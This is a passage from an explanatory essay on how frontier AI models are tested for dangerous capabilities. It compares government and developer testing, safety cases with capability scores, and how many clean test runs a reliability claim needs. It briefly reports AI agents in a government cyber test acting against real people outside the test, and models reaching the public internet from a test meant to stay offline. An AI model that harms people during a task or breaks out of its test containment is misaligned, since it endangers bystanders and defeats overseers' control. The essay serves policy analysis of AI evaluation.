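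Government testers can also make serious mistakes. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents it had deliberately given internet access for a cyber test had acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its work only around the start of October. Private testers have had similar problems. OpenAI reports that its models reached the public internet in an incident at Irregular, which had meant to keep that test offline. A country that relies on one testing body has no alternative during a pause like AISI's.

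In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, object to the kind of test being used, rather than to who runs it. In engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and bodies such as AISI have replaced safety cases with general capability tests, which can't show that a model is safe for, say, choosing military targets or running a command system. They also want elected governments, not AI developers, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

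Passing a few tests doesn't show that a safety system is reliable. Engineers grade these systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest of the four grades allows failure up to 10% of the time, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. Suppose an AI system for blocking attacks passes 12 tests out of 12. By the calculation used for Astra, it could still fail 22% of the time, which is too often for even the lowest grade. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets that grade would take 29 tests in a row without a failure, and the highest grade would take about 30,000. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use.

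But a warning about attackers requires much less evidence than a promise of safety. One successful attack is enough to show that a model can carry it out under those conditions, and a criminal who fails nine times can try again. Khlaaf and West call many claims about AI's capabilities speculative. That was easier to defend in 2025, but Zero Energy is a demonstration, despite its limits. Their argument is strongest when someone cites a capability score as a reason to buy a model. A defence ministry that read about Astra's 12 successes and bought it to protect its networks would have learned almost nothing about how reliably it does that job.

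Ferren wants federal benchmarks for AI security tools so that buyers can choose based on "verifiable performance claims". Such benchmarks would help buyers compare products, but Khlaaf and West's objection would still apply unless the benchmarks resembled each buyer's own systems.

The developers' best argument is that they have more access to a model than outsiders do. They can test it during training, try every version and look at its internal workings, and they know which results might be due to a faulty test. Outsiders often see only what a developer chooses to share, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence. If a rule excluded developers' own tests, policymakers would miss some of the earliest warnings. OpenAI says that Astra found and combined two previously unknown software flaws during testing, and no outside body could have reported that sooner.

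But developers have a large stake in the result, and it doesn't always bias them in the direction people expect. A developer may be able to release a model sooner by understating a danger, or attract customers and investors by overstating an ability. Readers therefore can't easily correct for bias by adjusting a developer's figure up or down. The claim about the two flaws should at least become checkable. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, and if the maintainers publish fixes, outsiders can see how serious the flaws were.
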